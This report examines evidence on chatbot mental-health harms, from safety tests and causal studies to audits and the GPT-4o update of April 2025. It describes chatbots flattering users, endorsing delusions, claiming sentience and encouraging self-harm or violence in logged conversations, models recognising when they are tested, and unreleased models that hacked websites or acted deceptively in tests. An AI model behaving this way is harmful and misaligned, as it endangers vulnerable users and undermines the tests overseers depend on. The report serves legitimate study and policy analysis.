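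Six experts reviewed the definitions that GPT-5.4 used, but not the grades it gave. Errors in those grades would matter most for the safer products. Claude and GPT-5.5 had at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. If GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 3 percent of replies at random, 46 percent of conversations with 20 safe replies would have at least one flag. Errors at that rate cannot explain the results for the companion apps, which averaged 15 flags per conversation.

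### What a clean result proves

Suppose a chatbot passes every conversation in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. In a million similar conversations a week, that would be 3,000 failures:

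| Clean test conversations | Upper limit on failure rate | Most failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. They also apply only to conversations like those in the test. If one in 1,000 of the million conversations involves suicidal thoughts, 1,000 tests of suicide risk without a failure are consistent with up to three failures a week, not 3,000. VERA-MH costs roughly a dollar per conversation, so a large company could afford even 300,000 tests.

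If the grading model catches only a share s of failures and finds none in n conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(s × n). For example, if it catches 80 percent of failures and finds none in 1,000 conversations, the limit is 0.375 percent.

Reusing the same profiles can raise the limit much further. Suppose an operator runs 100 profiles ten times each to get 1,000 conversations. If the chatbot's success depends entirely on the profile, the test contains only 100 independent cases and the limit is 3 percent. Adding new profiles is therefore more informative than rerunning old ones. But more runs cannot correct for differences between simulated and real users, and the comparison of Ash's test results with its real conversations could not measure those differences.

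### Tuning to the test

Companies can also improve their scores by preparing for a particular test. Spring Health's own AI, which helps people get ready for a first therapy session, first scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH. Mathew writes in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the results showed the AI needed to support users better while they waited for a human clinician. After the company made changes, the score rose to 82, and the company now uses this result to compare its product favourably with general-purpose chatbots. TechCrunch's *The Path, founded by Tony Robbins and Calm alums* (2026) reports that the start-up The Path claims a score of 95, against 65 for the best consumer chatbot.

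Finding faults to fix is a good reason to run a test, and Spring Health's change may well help real users. But once a company has used a test to guide its changes, a higher score on that test is weaker evidence that its chatbot is safe outside the test. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a chatbot to VERA-MH's published profiles, even though the conversations differ each time. Companies could also run the test repeatedly and publish only the best result, since no independent body has to check their settings.

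An outside body could keep some profiles secret and replace them regularly, much as Huang and colleagues kept their longer conversations private. If Tansy scored 95 on the public profiles and 75 on equally difficult secret ones, its operator would probably have tuned it to the public ones.

A chatbot might also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Repetitive or oddly polite simulated users could make a test easier to recognise, although the study doesn't show that chatbots behave better in suicide-risk tests.

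### Slow harms

Most of these tests cover only one conversation, and VERA-MH carries no memory from one conversation to the next. The tests would probably miss harm that builds gradually, as it did from Tansy's March fault.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a longer test, in which simulated users talk over 60 sessions to an assistant with memory. Some go through a scripted mental-health crisis, and the researchers examine whether the assistant accepts unsupported claims that the user has recovered. Control conversations without a crisis help show which results are due to the crisis. An operator could use this design to check whether its chatbot still considers a crisis from many sessions earlier.

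But the researchers decide when the crisis happens, regardless of what the chatbot said in earlier sessions. A simulated user also cannot lose sleep or friendships. Even a very long simulation can therefore show only how a chatbot responds to someone who is getting worse. Finding out whether the chatbot made them worse requires studies of real people.

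## Do chatbots cause the harms reported?

Studies of real people have to separate the harm a chatbot caused from harm that would have happened anyway. Adam's Law requires the same for covered harm. So many people use chatbots that many would die or fall ill after long conversations with one even if chatbots had no effect.

### How many deaths to expect anyway

The number of suicides to expect among a chatbot's users, if it has no effect on them, is:

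expected deaths per year = number of users × suicide rate

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). The world's suicide rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to World Health Organization data (UN News, 2025). At that rate, about 107,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or about 2,000 a week. Because they use ChatGPT weekly, most would have used it in the days before they died. Some would have told it about their plans, given how many users OpenAI finds expressing suicidal intent.

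The calculation is rough because OpenAI's method can count one person several times if they have several accounts or devices, and because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and country. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that the company has passed 1 billion users, and with that many the expected number is 89,000. But no plausible correction would bring the total near the number of deaths that have led to lawsuits. JCOTS counts five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI as of November 2025.

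If a chatbot raises the risk, the extra deaths are the expected deaths multiplied by the percentage increase. One can make a similar estimate for all chatbots in the United States. About half of American adults use them. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) provisionally counts 48,789 suicides in 2025. If users are at the same risk as other people, they account for about 24,400 of those deaths.

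| | ChatGPT's users worldwide | American chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides expected each year with no effect | 107,000 | 24,400 |
| Extra deaths if risk rises by 1% | 1,070 | 244 |
| Extra deaths if risk rises by 5% | 5,300 | 1,200 |
| Extra deaths if risk rises by 10% | 10,700 | 2,400 |

National statistics would not reveal a small increase in suicides caused by chatbots. American suicides fell from 49,476 in 2022, the peak year according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, to 48,824 in 2024. KFF suggests that this drop of 652 deaths had causes such as the 988 crisis line and distance from the pandemic. A 2 percent increase among chatbot users would add fewer deaths than that. A 10 percent increase should be visible, but the total barely moved between 2024 and 2025, so an effect that large is unlikely unless something else offset it. The national total also would not reveal a benefit if chatbots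 prevented 244 American suicides a year.

Suicide attempts are far more common than deaths, but their trend is no easier to interpret. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, found that among Americans aged 12 to 17, such visits fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. The 2025 rise is weak evidence of harm from chatbots, because the monthly number of suspected attempts rose by only about 2 percent. Most of the increase in the rate came from a fall in teenagers' other emergency visits. The large earlier decline spans ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, but that timing is also weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

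### People who report harm

Doctors have begun to publish individual cases, and in some of them there was clearly another cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s with substance-induced mania whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot after being diagnosed with psychosis. His heavy use cannot have started the illness, though it could have prolonged it.

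Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger collection of 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, published in September. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, gathered the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Two clinicians read each account.

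The clinicians identified delusions in 102 accounts, most often grandiose ones. In 50 of these, the chatbot reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Isolation appeared in 57 percent of all accounts, relationship breakdown in 33 percent and job loss in 17 percent. Four accounts described a suicide. Some of these figures may reflect the questions, because the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves and a list of harms to tick.

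A prior condition could explain many of the cases. About a third of the accounts mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this is probably an undercount because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about one. Among people writing about themselves, the share was 55 percent. The clinicians suspected that 45 percent of all the accounts described the start of a new mental illness, which would be more worrying. But they often disagreed about this, and their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

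Many people are missing from the collection. A person who still believes the delusion has no reason to report it as harm. Some families never see the conversations, and some users don't suspect the chatbot played a part. Only 13 accounts concern someone under 18, and 69 percent come from North America. People who used chatbots heavily and stayed well had no reason to fill in the form, and neither did people who developed similar delusions without a chatbot. Without both groups, nobody can tell from the collection whether delusions are more common among chatbot users than among other people.

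The timing of the reported harms hints at a causal effect, but it has other possible explanations. In most of the 86 accounts that give a date, the trouble began between April and September 2025. The flattering GPT-4o update came out in April, so this timing would be expected if the update made people ill. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and people who found the form when it opened in August 2025 were more likely to be dealing with something recent. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning signal and don't claim to show prevalence or cause.

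### What their conversations contain

Chat logs record what both sides wrote, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. The team defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model search for them. The model agreed with the majority of human labellers 78 percent of the time on a sample that both had labelled.

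The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 percent of their messages, and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in one of the next three messages. The team checked by hand every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 percent of the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10 percent. They encouraged violence after a third of the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts.

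This is good evidence that chatbots responded badly to people who were already in trouble. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. But Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, and they had no comparison group. A contented user's log might contain just as much flattery. Users exchanged most of the messages with GPT-4o, so newer models may behave differently.

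The logs also don't show the direction of cause. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic. Comparing the same conversations with and without the romance would settle this, but the logs contain only the conversations that happened.

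The logs are also not fully independent of the 185 accounts, because some of the 19 users came through the Human Line Project and may appear in both studies. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used a separate source, 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums. Addiction and dependence were prominent themes, which was almost inevitable because one of the forums is called ChatbotAddiction.

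### Psychiatric records

Psychiatric records avoid some of this self-selection because doctors and nurses write them for other reasons. Danish researchers searched about 10.7 million notes from a psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that 38 of these patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*.

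All 38 patients were already in psychiatric care, so the study provides little evidence on whether chatbots can make a healthy person ill. It provides more on whether they can make an ill person worse, but a patient whose delusions are worsening for other reasons may talk about them to a chatbot, and the psychiatrist then records both facts in the same note. The count could also be much too low, because staff were not required to ask about chatbots and the notes end in June 2025.

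In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is a sensible clinical warning, because advising one patient to be careful has little downside. It would be weaker support for a rule covering every user.

### Surveys of young people and other users

Surveys allow comparison because they include people who are doing well. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *Are lonely youngsters turning to chatbots for companionship?*, found that Danish high-school students who sought social support from chatbots were lonelier than other students. The same pattern appears among adults. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and concludes that problematic use, meaning use with signs of dependency and withdrawal, is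 associated with symptoms of mental illness.

The difficulty is that lonely and depressed people have more reason to seek out a chatbot. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 teenagers are depressed. Each year 10 percent of the depressed teenagers harm themselves, compared with 1 percent of the others. Half of the depressed teenagers use Tansy but only a fifth of the others do, and Tansy has no effect on anyone:

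| | Tansy users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed teenagers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other teenagers | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Teenagers who harm themselves | 1,160 | 1,640 |
| Share who harm themselves | 4.5% | 2.2% |

Tansy's users are twice as likely as non-users to harm themselves, even though Tansy is harmless. A researcher who knew which teenagers were depressed could compare users with non-users separately among those who were depressed and those who weren't, and the difference would disappear in both groups. In practice, surveys measure depression imperfectly, so some of the difference usually remains.

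Surveying the same people twice helps show whether chatbots cause harm, because a cause has to come before its effect. *Living with AI Companions* used this method to link using chatbots for companionship to lower well-being. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a similar finding from earlier research, in which people turned to AI companions out of loneliness and continued use could deepen their isolation. Repeated surveys are more persuasive than a single survey, but something else may still cause both the chatbot use and the harm. For example, a teenager who moves to a new school may lose friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all because of the move.

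Reports of benefit have the same weakness. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika, and 3 percent said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students surveyed were unusual because 90 percent of them were lonely, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes. They had also chosen to use Replika and kept using it, and the survey could not show how many would have recovered without it. Anyone who dismisses the 185 accounts of harm as anecdotes has the same reason to dismiss the reports from these 30 or so students.

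### Experiments

A randomised trial solves the problem of prior conditions by assigning chatbots to people at random. With enough people, the groups start out about equally lonely and depressed, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot.

The best-known trial is a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 adults in it talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. They were assigned to nine groups, which differed in how people used ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and what they talked about (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked).

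The differences between groups were modest. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

News coverage focused instead on the finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial chose how much to use it, so, as in a survey, loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

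In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Guingrich and Graziano report a trial of 183 people with a control group. For 21 days, participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or, in the control group, played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. People who wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on their relationships with people. But the trial did not assign participants to see the chatbot that way, so a difference in personality could explain both the perception and the reported influence.

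A small trial that finds no average effect may have missed a modest one. The average may also combine results from people who benefited and people who got worse. The much larger, month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no clear benefit to mental or social health, but warmer chatbots increased people's wish for AI companionship.

Flattery has clearer effects. JCOTS describes an experiment that assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those who received uncritical affirmation found later conversations with people more of an effort and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Prior loneliness can't easily explain this, because the assignment was random. But the experiment measured feelings about other people, so it doesn't show that flattery causes psychosis or suicide.

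Other experiments show benefits. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, talking to an AI companion can temporarily reduce loneliness, particularly when people feel heard. The strongest evidence is for Dartmouth's therapy chatbot, Therabot. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in people with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31 percent in people with anxiety. Both improvements were clearly larger than those in the waiting-list group.

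Both groups were already ill, so earlier illness cannot explain the gap between them. Attention and the hope of getting better could explain part of it, because people on the waiting list received neither. The benefits also may not last. JCOTS cite a study of chatbots trained for mental health in which depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. Therabot's result also does not carry over to Tansy, which was not designed as a treatment and whose conversations no clinician monitors.

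None of these trials could have detected a rare harm. Suppose a month with a chatbot causes psychosis in one user in 10,000, which would mean 120,000 cases among 1.2 billion users:

| Trial | People using a chatbot | Length of use | Compared with | Chance of including even one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the AI | 18% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | 9% |
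| Guingrich and Graziano | About 90 | 3 weeks | Word games | 1% |
| Heinz and colleagues | About 105 | 4 weeks | Waiting list | 1% |

A single case of psychosis would not prove that chatbots cause it either, because psychosis also occurs without them. Trials would need even more people to detect an effect on suicide. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the world's average suicide rate over a year, a trial would need about 265,000 people in each group. To detect a 10 percent increase, it would need about 18 million. Researchers could use smaller groups if they recruited people at high risk, but an ethics board would be reluctant to let them assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might make them worse. The longest of these trials also lasted only four weeks, while people in the 185 accounts had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months.

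### Whether to act before the cause is known

JCOTS concede that there is little evidence of a causal effect across the population, but still recommend legislation because they think the harms to some users are extreme enough to require it. They also draw on the history of social media, where voluntary commitments were largely ineffective, research moved too slowly to guide policy, and companies withheld the data that would have sped it up. On this view, waiting for proof rewards companies for withholding information. Regulators do act on a few deaths from other products, such as blind cords that strangle children, without requiring a controlled trial.

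The comparison with blind cords is imperfect. When a cord strangles someone, there is little doubt about the cause, but suicide has many causes, and some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots played no part. A log in which a chatbot explains how to tie a noose is closer to the blind-cord case. The log may not prove that the user would otherwise have lived, but it does show a fault in the chatbot, and one can judge that fault without knowing how often it leads to a death.

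People on the other side, such as Ambrose, worry that if chatbots comfort many lonely people and push a few towards suicide, a rule that drives all users away could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Those deaths would also go unnoticed, because they wouldn't lead to lawsuits. The Therabot trial and the short-term relief of loneliness make this a serious possibility. But Therabot is a supervised treatment, and no trial has shown that ordinary companion chatbots prevent suicides. It is therefore unproven whether chatbots do more good or more harm overall.

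How much this uncertainty matters depends on the rule. A legislature needs little causal evidence to forbid chatbots from encouraging suicide or endorsing delusions, because neither plausibly helps anyone. It also needs little to make companies share data on serious incidents, which JCOTS also recommends. Barring all under-18s from companion chatbots, as the GUARD Act would, is much harder to justify on present evidence, because a ban would remove any good the chatbots do along with the harm, and the trials by Kirk, Fang and Heinz and their colleagues enrolled only adults.

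## Can companies' own assessments be trusted, and do audits help?

Outsiders depend on the companies that sell chatbots for most of the evidence about harm in everyday use. The companies hold the logs, choose what to count and decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it once got that decision wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

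The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. In one of them, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training to reward the model's better replies. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had limited flattery, while the ratings favoured agreeable replies.

Before release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and questions about subjects such as suicide. None measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their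 work.

The only warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against favourable numbers and went ahead because the trial users had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see the problem. That night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

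No outside auditor would have acted that fast, which supports the argument for leaving safeguards to companies. But users' approval persuaded OpenAI to release the update, and that approval was partly a result of the fault. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem at Anthropic, where users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. OpenAI had also expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Under a law like California's, the operator first judges whether an update is substantial, so this one might not have triggered an assessment.

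OpenAI promised that problems with a model's personality or behaviour could block its release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy, run an early trial for volunteers, and announce subtle updates. It has since published test results on emotional reliance, but outsiders can't tell whether testers' impressions have ever stopped a release.

Later reporting suggests that commercial goals mattered more than OpenAI's account implies. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that trial users had been more likely to return daily to the flattering version, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that version too eager to keep conversations going. The newspaper also described an October 2025 internal memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by year-end. Its reporting relied partly on unnamed employees, and wanting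 more users does not prove that anyone knowingly accepted harm.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta rulebook allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rulebook. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. An auditor who checked only whether Meta followed its own rules could have found no violations.

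### Factories that chose their auditors

The best evidence on whether outside auditors report truthfully comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they hire and pay. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

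Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly put about half of the plants on the new system in 2009 and 2010. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones.

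The other plants continued to choose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Instead, they tended to report figures just below the legal limit. The results for particles in the air show this most clearly:

| | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Repeat readings at 75–100% of the limit |
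|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors working under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system made such false reports about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest firms joining. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

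Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Randomly assigning auditors does little good if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and repeat readings are a weak deterrent if auditors can still win business by being lenient. Honest reports also mattered more because the regulator could shut down a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a strong reason to respond.

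### Facebook and its assessor

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had misled users about who could see their information. Its order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess the programme every two years.

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of the assessment. For much of that period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was improperly collecting data on Facebook users, eventually up to 87 million of them. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates the collection to 2014–2016. Facebook knew about the collection during the period PwC assessed, but it is unclear whether the company told PwC.

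PwC's method made such an omission easy. Facebook's management wrote a statement about its own privacy programme and chose the criteria for judging it, according to Gray's *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). PwC then looked for evidence that the statement was true. Gray quotes a security expert who compared this kind of review to a "high-jump over a bar of their own design". A written policy often counts as evidence. A company can also change the standard from one assessment to the next, and MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook did so. In Gray's example, a proper audit would try to set up an account with a weak password instead of just checking that the company has a policy requiring strong ones.

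PwC reached the opposite conclusion in its 2019 report, which found that Facebook's controls were not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the FTC had been investigating for more than a year and Congress had questioned Facebook's chief executive, so the report came too late to serve as a warning. That July, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

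The new settlement required assessors to do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and barred them from relying mainly on what management told them, according to the FTC (2019). The agency could also approve or remove assessors. Facebook still selected the next one, Protiviti, but needed the government's approval. Protiviti's first report, in July 2021, found that the foundations of the privacy programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary, as quoted in the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*.

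In that 2023 document, the FTC used Protiviti's findings to accuse Facebook, now called Meta, of breaking the new order. It proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta could contest the allegations, and the public version omits most of the details. The new order also required more of the company, which gave an assessor more to criticise. Even so, the first assessor under the new rules reported serious gaps in its first assessment, without a scandal to prompt it.

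### The first European audits

The yearly audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act cover many more companies. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audits from the first round and found that most of the opinions on how companies assessed and reduced risks were favourable. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits. They mainly checked whether a company had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the law's requirements.

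Auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok met their main risk duties, because the European Commission was already investigating those companies. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) finds no legal basis for withholding an opinion and points out that audits are especially important where a regulator suspects a violation.

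Holznagel also found that EY largely judged Facebook by the text of the law and the company's own definitions of the law's terms. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not offer legal interpretations. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. A chatbot audit with the same exclusion would leave out the model itself. The audits did at least reveal some companies' internal standards, which outsiders can then dispute. Facebook, for example, considers a response to a complaint timely if it comes within 72 hours.

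*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors borrowed their methods from financial auditing, which checks whether a control exists and works at one moment. That approach suits financial accounts better than an algorithm that responds differently to each user. The paper cites earlier research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommends particular videos. For 34 percent of the videos shown to certain test accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's documents could easily have missed this.

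The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticises both the companies' own assessments and the audits for largely neglecting how a platform's design contributes to risk, and for giving few specifics about data and methods. European regulators have not filled these gaps. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the regulators' first joint overview of risks as mostly descriptive, with no clear link between its claims and its sources.

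Only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on risk management, and it did so even though the Commission was investigating. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management, then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. Albert acknowledges that companies are free to change auditors, and X may have managed its risks worse than the others did. But every other audit firm could see that FTI lost X as a client after giving those opinions.

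None of these studies measured whether the audits made the platforms safer. Albert points out that at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without judging whether the company had already skipped an assessment it should have done. This weakness would matter for chatbots. Tansy's auditor, for example, could recommend a better policy on updates without mentioning the March fault.

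### What a chatbot audit would need

California and the EU both let the company choose and pay its auditor, subject to independence rules. Gujarat also had independence rules, but they didn't prevent widespread false reporting. A state could instead assign auditors from its registry, pay them a fixed fee from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

Repeating the crisis referral test would be cheap, at about a dollar per conversation. Suppose an auditor reports that Tansy failed to give a referral in four of 200 long test conversations, or 2 percent, when the true rate is 6 percent. A second team running 200 new conversations should find about 12 failures. The chance of its finding four or fewer is below 1 percent, so it would probably expose the false report. But Tansy gets a new version every three weeks, so the operator would have to keep the audited version available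 for the second team.

Testing the model can also catch faults that even a good auditor could miss by checking only procedures. In April 2025 OpenAI ran its tests, held a user trial and consulted its experts, so an auditor checking procedures might have found nothing wrong. Someone who tested the model for flattery would have had a better chance of finding the fault. The auditor should still check procedures, particularly who can stop a release and whether anyone recorded the testers' doubts. To learn about actual harm, the auditor would also need to check the operator's counts against a sample of real conversations and follow some users over time, which the European auditors did not attempt.

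The operator should not set the pass mark alone, because an auditor who merely applies it will approve any chatbot that meets it, even if the mark is lenient. A regulator could set the pass mark, or the operator could publish it so that others can object.

Companies reply that all this is expensive, and they have a point, since the fixed audit fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants usually paid. If a thorough chatbot audit cost $600,000, it would take 0.5 percent of the annual revenue of Tansy's operator, but 30 percent of the revenue of a startup that earns $2 million a year. Charging every operator the same share of its revenue would make audits affordable for startups, although large companies might resent paying for their rivals' audits.

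Another argument for secrecy is that published details could help rivals copy a product or help users evade its safeguards. This is a good reason to withhold test questions and filter settings, but not failure rates. Facebook's case offers little support for the California Chamber of Commerce's claim that confidentiality makes assessments more candid. According to the Daily Herald, PwC's 54-page report was so heavily redacted that readers could not tell exactly what the firm had examined. Despite this secrecy, the report missed the main problem. An operator could safely publish the version tested, the number of conversations run, the number that failed, the limit on failures and what the auditor could not examine.

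Privacy is the companies' strongest argument against giving auditors access to user data. Outside access has led to serious abuse before, when Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through an app built by an academic. Where tests with simulated users are not enough, auditors could read real conversations only if the users had agreed, and only on the operator's premises, without taking copies.

### The FTC's subpoenas

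A regulator can also demand information directly from companies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that it can use before deciding whether to sue. The agency confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

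Each FTC subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". The subpoenas mainly followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, but the investigation concerns consumer protection, so it could also cover what the companies told users about safety.

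This power lets the FTC obtain internal messages that an auditor might never ask to see, and the company can't replace the investigator. The FTC could establish, for example, who overruled OpenAI's expert testers in April 2025 and what those people knew about the effect on daily use. But investigations can take years, much of the evidence may stay confidential, and the agency's priorities change with its leadership. The FTC also has to suspect a problem before it investigates. It reopened the Facebook case in March 2018, after the press exposed Cambridge Analytica and about two years after the data collection ended.

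## Do the required safeguards reduce harm, and what do they cost?

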